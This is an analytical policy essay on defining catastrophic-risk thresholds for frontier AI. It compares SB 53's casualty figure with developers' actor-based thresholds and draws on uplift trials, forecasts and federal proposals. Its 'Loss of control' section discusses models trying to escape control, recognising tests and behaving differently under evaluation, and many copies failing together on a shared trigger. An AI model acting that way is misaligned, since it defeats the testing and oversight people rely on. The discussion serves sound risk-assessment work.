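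The chance that deaths exceed the legal threshold depends on the weapon, the place and nearby medical care. Epidemiologists and emergency planners can estimate it for a given scenario, but an AI developer usually can't without their help.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 1,000 novices and five well-resourced teams try to carry out an attack, and a new model helps both groups.

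| | 1,000 novices | Five well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| Chance that a success passes the legal figure | 1 in 5 | 9 in 10 |
| Qualifying incidents a year without the model | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Qualifying incidents a year with the model | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| Incidents a year that the model adds | 0.018 | 0.09 |

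The model makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed and a team only three times as likely, but it adds five times as much risk through the teams. They account for about one extra incident every 11 years, compared with one every 56 years for the novices. A developer that looked only at relative uplift would wrongly treat the novices as the greater concern. If the teams were making a known weapon, neither of Anthropic's two thresholds would cover them.

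The result depends heavily on the number of novices. With 5,000 instead of 1,000, the two groups would add the same risk. The model could also bring in attackers who would otherwise never have started. If 1,000 novices tried without the model and 4,600 tried with it, the added risk would again be 0.09 a year, even though each novice's chance of success was the same as before.

To estimate deaths instead of incidents, the analyst replaces the chance of passing the legal figure with the average number of deaths per successful attack. Suppose a successful novice kills 40 people on average and a successful team kills 2,000. The model adds about the same number of successful attacks in each group, 0.09 a year among the novices and 0.10 among the teams, but it adds 3.6 expected deaths a year through the novices and 200 through the teams.

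SB 53 covers incidents to which a model "materially contributes", which isn't quite the same as added risk. If all five teams use the model, it may contribute to all 0.135 of their expected incidents, including the 0.045 that would have happened anyway. A court could therefore consider a larger number than the 0.09 that the model adds.

Safeguards reduce the added risk by keeping some attackers from getting the model's help. Suppose filters and account checks stop nine in ten novices but only half the teams, because teams have the resources to look for ways around them. The novices' added risk falls from 0.018 to 0.0018, the teams' falls from 0.09 to 0.045, and the total falls by a little more than half. Safeguards that stopped half the novices and nine in ten teams would cut the total by about five-sixths. A company that reports only the share of dangerous requests it blocks could miss this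 difference, since most requests of that kind probably come from novices.

Anterola and colleagues express the effect of safeguards as a single multiplier. It is 1 for public access through the company's own service and less than 1 for access for vetted customers. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and build the model into other tools.

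### Trials with novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

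Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35.

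For the novices in the invented example, a multiplier of 1.32 would raise the expected incidents from 0.002 a year to about 0.0026. The top of the range would raise them to 0.0047, and the bottom would lower them to 0.0014. So the trial is evidence against a tenfold uplift from mid-2025 models on this kind of work, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

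The 6.6% success rate isn't an estimate of a novice attacker's chance of success. The trial was easier than an attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials, set up a workplace or join the separate tasks into one project. It may have been harder in other ways, because a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong.

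In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that using the wrong materials or method helped explain the result, which some people had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. They studied one task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing the laboratory work. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 had succeeded.

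Many of the failures therefore happened before hands-on skill mattered, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 2025 trial is thus a poor guide to the current chance of success, which is probably higher. Their findings don't show how much higher, because better advice doesn't guarantee that people will carry it out correctly.

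Models help far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the novices' accuracy at roughly 5% without models and 17% with them.

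An attacker has to complete every step, so a fourfold gain on written problems doesn't mean a fourfold gain in successful attacks. Suppose a project has four steps and a novice's chances of completing them are 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. Multiplying these gives the 1 in 100,000 of the invented example. If a model made the first step certain, the overall chance would rise only to 5 in 100,000, because almost everyone would still fail at one of the other three. Anterola and colleagues make the same argument about biology, where models help most with information and less with physical work. They also caution that some steps can be completed in several ways, which makes the overall chance higher than a single chain of steps suggests, and that laboratory automation is already lowering some of the physical barriers.

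Smaller trials add little precision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies from 2023 to 2026, including an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift and a ten-person laboratory pilot in which the AI group did somewhat better. The pilot appears to be *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which gave people with no laboratory experience a common but complex task. With five people in each group, one person's performance could change the result.

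Reflection, an AI developer, chose a different baseline for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The company gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used its new model, Beam, and the others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This comparison measures what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, not what either model adds to a search engine. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but it also reported a small sample and a large outlier, which are reasons to call the result inconclusive.

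The evidence on skilled people is thinner, although the invented example suggests that they may matter more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Anterola and colleagues collected results from Anthropic's trials with experts, who wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a protocol with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

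Even a good trial soon goes out of date. One of the 2025 trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but the author thinks later trials could be quicker and proposes running them about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use on every model. Trials with expert teams would be harder, because there are fewer experts to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success in designing something new.

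### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because researchers can build a practice network and let people attack it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

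Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If real attackers respond the same way, a model increases how many people attempt an attack as well as their chance of success. An uplift trial can easily miss the increase in attempts, because everyone in it has already agreed to take part.

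Newer models can sometimes complete an attack without a skilled person. Anterola and colleagues report that models released before April 2026 never completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But if a model can carry out the whole attack, a novice's chance of success may approach an expert's, and a threshold based on the user's training becomes less informative.

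To convert such results into dollar losses, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of that level. These figures depend on the researchers' own assumptions about how many attacks AI would add and how well safeguards work, and they leave out any help that AI gives defenders.

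The $68 billion can't be compared directly with SB 53's $1 billion, as the paper acknowledges; it is a yearly total over many attacks, while SB 53's figure is for damage from a single incident. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes by less skilled attackers. Ten thousand frauds of $1 million each would cost $10 billion, but none would meet SB 53's threshold. The total also includes spending on defence, which isn't damage to property.

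*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks the calculation into four factors by separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. In seven of its nine scenarios, 2025 AI systems increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI didn't consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts gave estimates for all nine.

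The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that experts could see which estimates they disagree about, which is harder when they use only labels such as "high risk".

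### Forecasts of a large epidemic

Some researchers ask experts for the final probability instead of estimating each factor separately. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

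Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the expected deaths are at least 300 a year in the first case and at least 1,500 in the second. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level on the test until after 2030, but the researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The survey also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, their median estimate fell to 0.4%. On these figures, the two measures together remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. A developer can't take credit for the whole reduction, because it controls its model's protections but not the screening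 of DNA orders.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. This allowed a rare check on the forecasters' judgment. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which was wrong about both the baseline and the uplift. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

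After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a very large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate was then 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled the forecast risk from the original 0.3%. The formula would give the same result if novices accounted for about a third of the baseline risk and AI helped nobody else. The forecasters may also have considered steps that the trial left out.

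The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the first survey of the 77 forecasters, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts also concern a different event from the one in the state laws. Their threshold of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the legal figure of 50, and "human-caused" epidemics include those started by laboratory accidents. A forecaster could reasonably think AI barely changes the risk of such an epidemic but greatly increases the risk of an attack that injures 70 people.

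### What nobody can estimate well

The number of people who attempt a biological attack is the weakest figure, because there have been so few sophisticated attempts. Anterola and colleagues argue that none of the factors can be observed in this field. Nobody has recorded how often a complete modern attack succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can improve their estimates by discussing them, but cannot check them against real attacks.

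Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. In the invented example, the novices cause 0.002 qualifying incidents a year without the model and 0.02 with it. The chance of 50 years passing without an incident is 90% at the lower rate and still 37% at the higher one. So 50 years without an incident would be only weak evidence that the model had not made novices ten times as dangerous.

Rare, very large harms make expected deaths hard to estimate. If 99 attacks in 100 kill ten people each and the other kills a million, the average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, but someone who had seen only the 99 smaller attacks would estimate ten. The legal figure is easier to estimate because it counts an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills a million as one qualifying incident each, but it doesn't reflect how much worse the second attack is.

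Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the three factors for the novices could be about three times too high or too low, the estimate of 0.02 incidents a year could be anything from about 0.0007 to 0.5. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, since all three errors would have to be in the same direction to reach either extreme. But a developer could pick numbers in that range to support almost any decision.

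The relative change is often easier to know. Even if nobody knows whether there are five teams or fifty, the model in the example triples their expected incidents, provided it doesn't change how many of them try. This is a practical reason for developers to measure uplift, although the measurement doesn't show whether the risk that tripled was large or negligible.

### Loss of control

The formula doesn't work when a model evades its developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53, because there are no human attackers to count or to receive uplift. The baseline risk is also zero, since this risk wouldn't exist without the model, so all of it counts as added risk.

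A replacement calculation would have to start with the number of times the model runs with enough access to do serious damage. The analyst would multiply that number by the chance that the model acts against its instructions, the chance that nobody stops it in time, and the chance that the resulting harm exceeds the legal figure. The developer knows the number of runs on its own service much better than anyone knows the number of would-be attackers, but the chance that the model misbehaves would be the hardest factor to estimate.

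Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and it never tries to escape. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of escape attempts is below about 3 in 10,000 runs. If customers run the model 100 million times a year, that rate would allow up to 30,000 attempts a year. The rule applies only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

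Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they can fail for the same reason at the same time, whereas novices mostly make different mistakes in different places. If a thousand copies of one agent all responded to the same trigger, failures that would each have been too small to matter could add up to one very large incident. An expected number of failures per year doesn't show how likely they are to happen together.

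Automated AI research could make loss of control more likely, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that modelling its paths to harm isn't currently feasible because it has no precedent. They instead propose a threshold that a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months. This threshold doesn't involve an actor or a number of casualties, so a company whose model crossed it would still have no estimate to compare with the legal figure of 50.

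## Arguments for defining the danger by harm, by actor or by both

Legislators had reasons to define the danger by the number of people hurt, even though nobody can reliably estimate that number for a model. Developers had reasons to describe an attacker instead. Some researchers want to combine the approaches by first deciding how much harm is tolerable and then working out which capabilities a model can be allowed to have.

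*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early version of the combined proposal. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. California's definition in SB 53 gives a figure for severity but none for likelihood, and Anthropic's CB-1 gives no figure for either, so neither is a risk threshold in this sense.

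### The case for a harm figure

The argument for defining the danger by harm starts from the premise that the public cares about deaths, injuries and losses, and about a model's abilities only because they can lead to these. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on capabilities can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, whereas a limit on risk concerns the harm itself. Established safety practice also focuses on harm: ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes this definition in its review of how AI companies' practice differs from that of older industries.

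The public also cares about harms that a high casualty or damage threshold leaves out, such as 20 separate poisonings that together injure 100 people. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the thresholds in the US bills with the EU's wider approach, which includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage.

Koessler and colleagues partly defend the high figure. They think limits on AI developers are most justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable instead. Customers cheated by a bank's chatbot can sue the bank, but there is no such company between a model's developer and a terrorist. This is a good reason to start with large incidents, but it doesn't help the victims of the 20 poisoners, who used the model directly. A second figure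 would help them more. Regulators in other industries often set one limit for the risk of death to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. SB 53 has only the equivalent of the limit for large accidents, and a legislature could add a limit on the total injuries a model contributes to in a year.

Critics also call the figure of 50 arbitrary, and the legislative record supports them because it barely explains the choice. Figures vary widely in other industries too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Those regulators differed 100,000-fold despite having far better data. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* speculates that lawmakers set the casualty figure as low as they thought they could get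 away with, and welcomes having one at all. That seems reasonable for a figure that triggers a duty to assess and disclose, but one that limits what a government may do needs a better justification.

The next premise is that a definition based on the amount of harm applies whichever malicious actor the developer considers, so a company can't avoid it by studying only misuse by students. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable.

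A definition by harm is hard to apply before a model's release because nobody can yet count casualties. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised legislators to match each threshold to the purpose of the rule. They also listed three practical concerns: when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They were writing about which companies and models a law should cover, but the same concerns apply to a definition of danger. A model's impact becomes known only after deployment, and for open models even the developer may never learn it. They called thresholds based on risk tests and observed impact "promising" but found practical problems with both.

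So a company has to rely on an estimate before release, and its choice of which actors to consider can still affect that estimate through its assumptions. If it assumes that ten people a year will try to make a weapon instead of 1,000, its estimate falls a hundredfold. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor judge each step of an attack. An assessor who judges only how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen would find it harder to manipulate the final estimate. Manipulation would still be possible, because someone has to choose the steps and multiply the results.

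Supporters also expect a numerical harm threshold to remain useful as technology changes. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds future-proof because regulators don't have to name particular safeguards, so companies can find cheaper or better ones. Anthropic (2025) gave a related reason for endorsing SB 53, saying it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

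The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) warned the California group that quantitative thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, using training compute as its example. The warning applies less to harm thresholds, because a better algorithm can reduce the computation a dangerous model needs without making 51 deaths any less serious. The list of conduct attached to the harm threshold becomes outdated faster than the threshold itself. Nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic proposed a federal list that included automated AI research, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

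### The case for describing an actor

Developers base their thresholds on what they can test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would "significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools". A company can test this by giving the model to people resembling that actor and seeing what they achieve. Bommasani and colleagues thought test results might suit a rule meant to discourage misuse, partly because outsiders could repeat the tests. Koessler and colleagues consider model evaluation results much less uncertain than risk estimates.

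The word "significantly" weakens this premise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Suppose a model raises a novice's success rate on a laboratory task from 5% to 8%. One evaluator could call that significant because the rate rose by more than half, and another could dismiss it because only three more novices in a hundred would succeed. A company could fix this without mentioning deaths by stating in advance which task it will use and what increase would count as significant.

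The Google DeepMind paper gives a reason not to fix the threshold permanently, which is that society adapts to AI. It expects companies to revise their thresholds and safeguards as they reassess the danger. Help that would be dangerous today might matter less once every DNA supplier screens its orders. But a company that can revise a threshold after seeing the test results can do so to suit itself. If companies published a numerical threshold and changed it only between models, with reasons, they could still adapt, and self-serving changes would be easier to spot.

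The phrase "relative to existing tools" causes a separate problem because the baseline can shift. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The researchers warn that shifting baselines can hide a gradual build-up of risk that a fixed baseline year would reveal. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but avoids the problem by requiring that a new system add no risk.

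Naming the actor also helps a company choose safeguards. Filters and account checks may stop most science graduates, but a company worried about a well-funded team also has to guard against stolen weights and fake laboratories with convincing paperwork. An engineer can't tell from the figure of 50 casualties which of these threats to work on.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that companies have only partly used this advantage. Their capability thresholds determine what a developer must do as models improve, but give little guidance on which users may have access to a dangerous capability. The paper proposes using the same thresholds and tests to assign access tiers. A vaccine laboratory could then keep access to a capability that the company withholds from an anonymous user of the same model.

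Critics object that developers choose which actor their thresholds describe. A company that considers only novices can pass its own test with a model that would be very useful to experts. This is a serious objection to the current arrangement, but a legislature could specify the actor instead. The EU's Code of Practice already does this for model thieves, whom it describes as ten professionals with €1 million.

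A harder objection to answer is that actor-based thresholds ignore how many such actors exist. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Ziosi and colleagues made the same criticism in 2026. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too loose if there are thousands of would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues point out that it can also make a threshold too strict if attackers can't get access to the model or society has good defences.

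Developers can fairly reply that they don't know the number. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups. It makes sense for a company to measure what it can see, but then somebody else has to supply the rest, and no US state law or company policy gives anyone that job.

### Working back from a tolerable harm

Koessler and colleagues propose a procedure that would use both kinds of information. A regulator or company first decides what likelihood and severity of harm is tolerable. Analysts then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm, starting with a few important scenarios. From these they work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would keep it below. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mostly relies on for day-to-day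 decisions.

The thousand novices from the previous section show how this would work. Without the model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and one success in five causes more than 50 casualties. Suppose a legislature will tolerate one extra attack of that size per century, or 0.01 a year:

> tolerable increase in each novice's chance = 0.01 ÷ (1,000 × 1/5) = 5 in 100,000

A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it raises a novice's chance from 1 to 6 in 100,000. The model in the example raised it to 10 in 100,000, so without safeguards it exceeds the limit. With filters that stop nine novices in ten, the model adds 0.0018 attacks a year, well within the limit. If there are 5,000 novices, the threshold drops to 2 in 100,000, and the same filters leave the model barely within the limit, at 0.009 attacks a year.

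The calculation also removes some of the developer's freedom to choose a convenient actor. The five well-resourced teams in the example add 0.09 attacks a year, nine times the limit, so a company that had considered only novices would get the wrong answer. The limit has to cover both groups together, and someone has to divide it between them. US regulators of rocket launches had a similar problem when they set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI regulators would also have to decide whether each company gets its own limit of 0.01 attacks a year, since ten companies at that limit would together add one attack every ten years.

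A sceptic could ask why estimates too unreliable to decide whether to release a model should be reliable enough to set its threshold. Koessler and colleagues reply that for now the estimates should inform thresholds without determining them, alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as backup protections. Setting a threshold well before a release also helps, because it gives outsiders time to criticise the assumptions. But no laboratory trial can detect a change from 1 to 6 in 100,000. Experts would have to judge which test score corresponds to that change, and they could be wrong by more than the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one.

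The proposal also leaves companies considerable discretion. A company could find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability has large benefits or because the company distrusts the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but they hope that risk thresholds will play a larger role as estimates improve, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set those thresholds. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than airlines or manufacturers.

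AI companies had made only limited progress by 2026. OpenAI had a harm figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and a set of capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company hadn't explicitly linked the two or said how many thousands it meant. The assessment recommended stating a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of danger, ideally with probabilities. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying AI companies' criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an open problem. They also warned that numbers can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different dangers.

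### Proposals for a federal definition

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a combined approach. Like the state laws, it pairs a harm figure with thresholds that developers set for themselves. It also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which has no counterpart in SB 53. Under that definition, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

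This fills the gap SB 53 leaves about likelihood, but by comparing harms with benefits instead of setting a limit. Suppose a model is expected to save 1,000 lives a year through better medicines and cause 200 deaths a year through attacks. Its safeguards would seem acceptable even if a cheap filter could reduce the deaths to 20. British safety law and many regulators elsewhere avoid this result by requiring companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators estimated them from company revenue, but Koessler and colleagues note that this method would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

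The bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause, so the clause could cover a supervised hacking attack that kills 500 hospital patients, which SB 53 leaves out. And it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". That moves the definition closer to uplift, because the test now depends on what help people can get elsewhere. The new wording may also create a loophole, because a developer could argue that help is "publicly available" if a free downloadable model gives it. The bill's exclusion for public information doesn't apply if the only other source is a foundation model, but the weapons clause has no such qualification.

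*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for federal law published in June 2026, defines catastrophic risk by "significant death, injury, or damage". It gives no figures, so an agency would have to decide what counts as "significant", though a footnote recommends following SB 53's definition. The proposal concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Developers would have to publish the threat models they use, match them to their models' abilities and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. An outsider should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk from public information. One document would then cover both harm and actors, but Anthropic doesn't say how much remaining risk is too much.

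A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, uses the figures to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model that might hurt 45 people would fall outside some of SB 53's duties to assess and report, while under the draft the government couldn't use this power to block it.

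That explains much of the hostility to a figure that had drawn little attention in state law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. This is a little unfair, since California's legislators chose the number, but it is reasonable to want more justification for a limit on government power than for a reporting threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. The law would then fix the casualty figure with no official standard for how likely the harm may be. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state law and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

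*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different approach, a duty of care for AI companies that senators were negotiating in September. Such a duty normally requires reasonable precautions however many people could be harmed, so it may not need a casualty figure. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the bill by the kind of threat, "biological or nuclear", according to Semafor. The negotiators had not yet released a text.

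### Where the sides really disagree

The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can estimate deaths from test scores, since hardly anyone disputes that deaths matter more or that test scores are easier to obtain. Supporters of actor-based thresholds doubt that analysts can estimate the number of attackers and their chances of success well enough to be useful. One way to find out would be to give several independent teams the same test results and intelligence on malicious groups, then compare their estimates. If the estimates differed by a factor of three, they could still all be wrong, but a legislature could set a limit on estimated harm with a margin for error. If they differed by a factor of 1,000, a company could choose almost any answer, and it would be safer to rely on capabilities.

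Supporters of harm figures doubt that uplift in a test is a good guide to harm in the world. Cyberattacks offer the best evidence because they are frequent. If successful attacks by unskilled criminals rise after the release of models that gave novices a lot of help in trials, but not after the release of models that gave little, then the tests are a useful guide to harm. Researchers would have to allow for improvements in defence over the same period. Biological attacks are too rare for this comparison, so finding this pattern in cyberattacks would support thresholds like CB-1 only indirectly.

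People who object to the figure of 50 expect much of the damage to come from many small incidents, while its defenders worry more about a few disasters. Incident reports could help settle this if they included harms well below the legal figure. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable harms and widening it as evidence comes in. They would start narrow because earlier reporting systems sometimes collected so much that important reports got lost. If legislators never widen the set, the reports will cover only large incidents and will seem to confirm that these are the ones that matter.

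People also disagree about how far to trust developers to choose the actor for a threshold or to estimate deaths. Outside evaluators could repeat a company's assessment on the same model and compare verdicts. Researchers could also check whether companies tend to loosen their thresholds shortly before a model would cross them. A pattern across several companies would be much stronger evidence than one such revision.

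No experiment can determine how much risk people should accept. Regulators in other industries have decided this by looking at risks people already take (such as driving), by copying limits from elsewhere, or by weighing costs against benefits. The US nuclear regulator also consulted the public when it set its safety goals in the 1980s.

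## How developers fit their thresholds to the laws

One clause of SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(2), connects the legislature's figure of 50 casualties to developers' own thresholds. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses how to test for a risk of harm on the scale the legislature set.

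The clause doesn't specify an actor, a baseline or a passing score. It allows several tiers but doesn't require more than one. A company also doesn't have to explain why a model that reaches its threshold would create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties. It could satisfy the wording by describing a threshold based on a biology graduate or on a benchmark score of 70%.

The word "could" still sets some limit, because the thresholds have to pick out models that could pose the risk. At least one should therefore be low enough to catch a model that might help to kill 60 people. A company whose only weapons threshold concerns pandemics that kill millions will miss models that are dangerous only on a smaller scale.

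Other duties depend on the same assessment. The framework must describe the safeguards the company applies in response to the results, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The report that accompanies a release must summarise them. If a company sets its threshold too high, it could accurately report that its model hadn't reached the threshold and add no safeguards, even though the model poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

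### Anthropic's separate document for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company also kept its voluntary policy. In a footnote to that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning and does not adopt any statutory definition. It explains that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most.

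The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the policy does. In the announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation on its commitments page (Anthropic, 2026). The EU's Code specifies this risk, but California's definition leaves it out. The six criminals who attacked 40 hospitals and the builder of a dirty bomb therefore fall under the compliance framework's categories, although the voluntary thresholds omit both.

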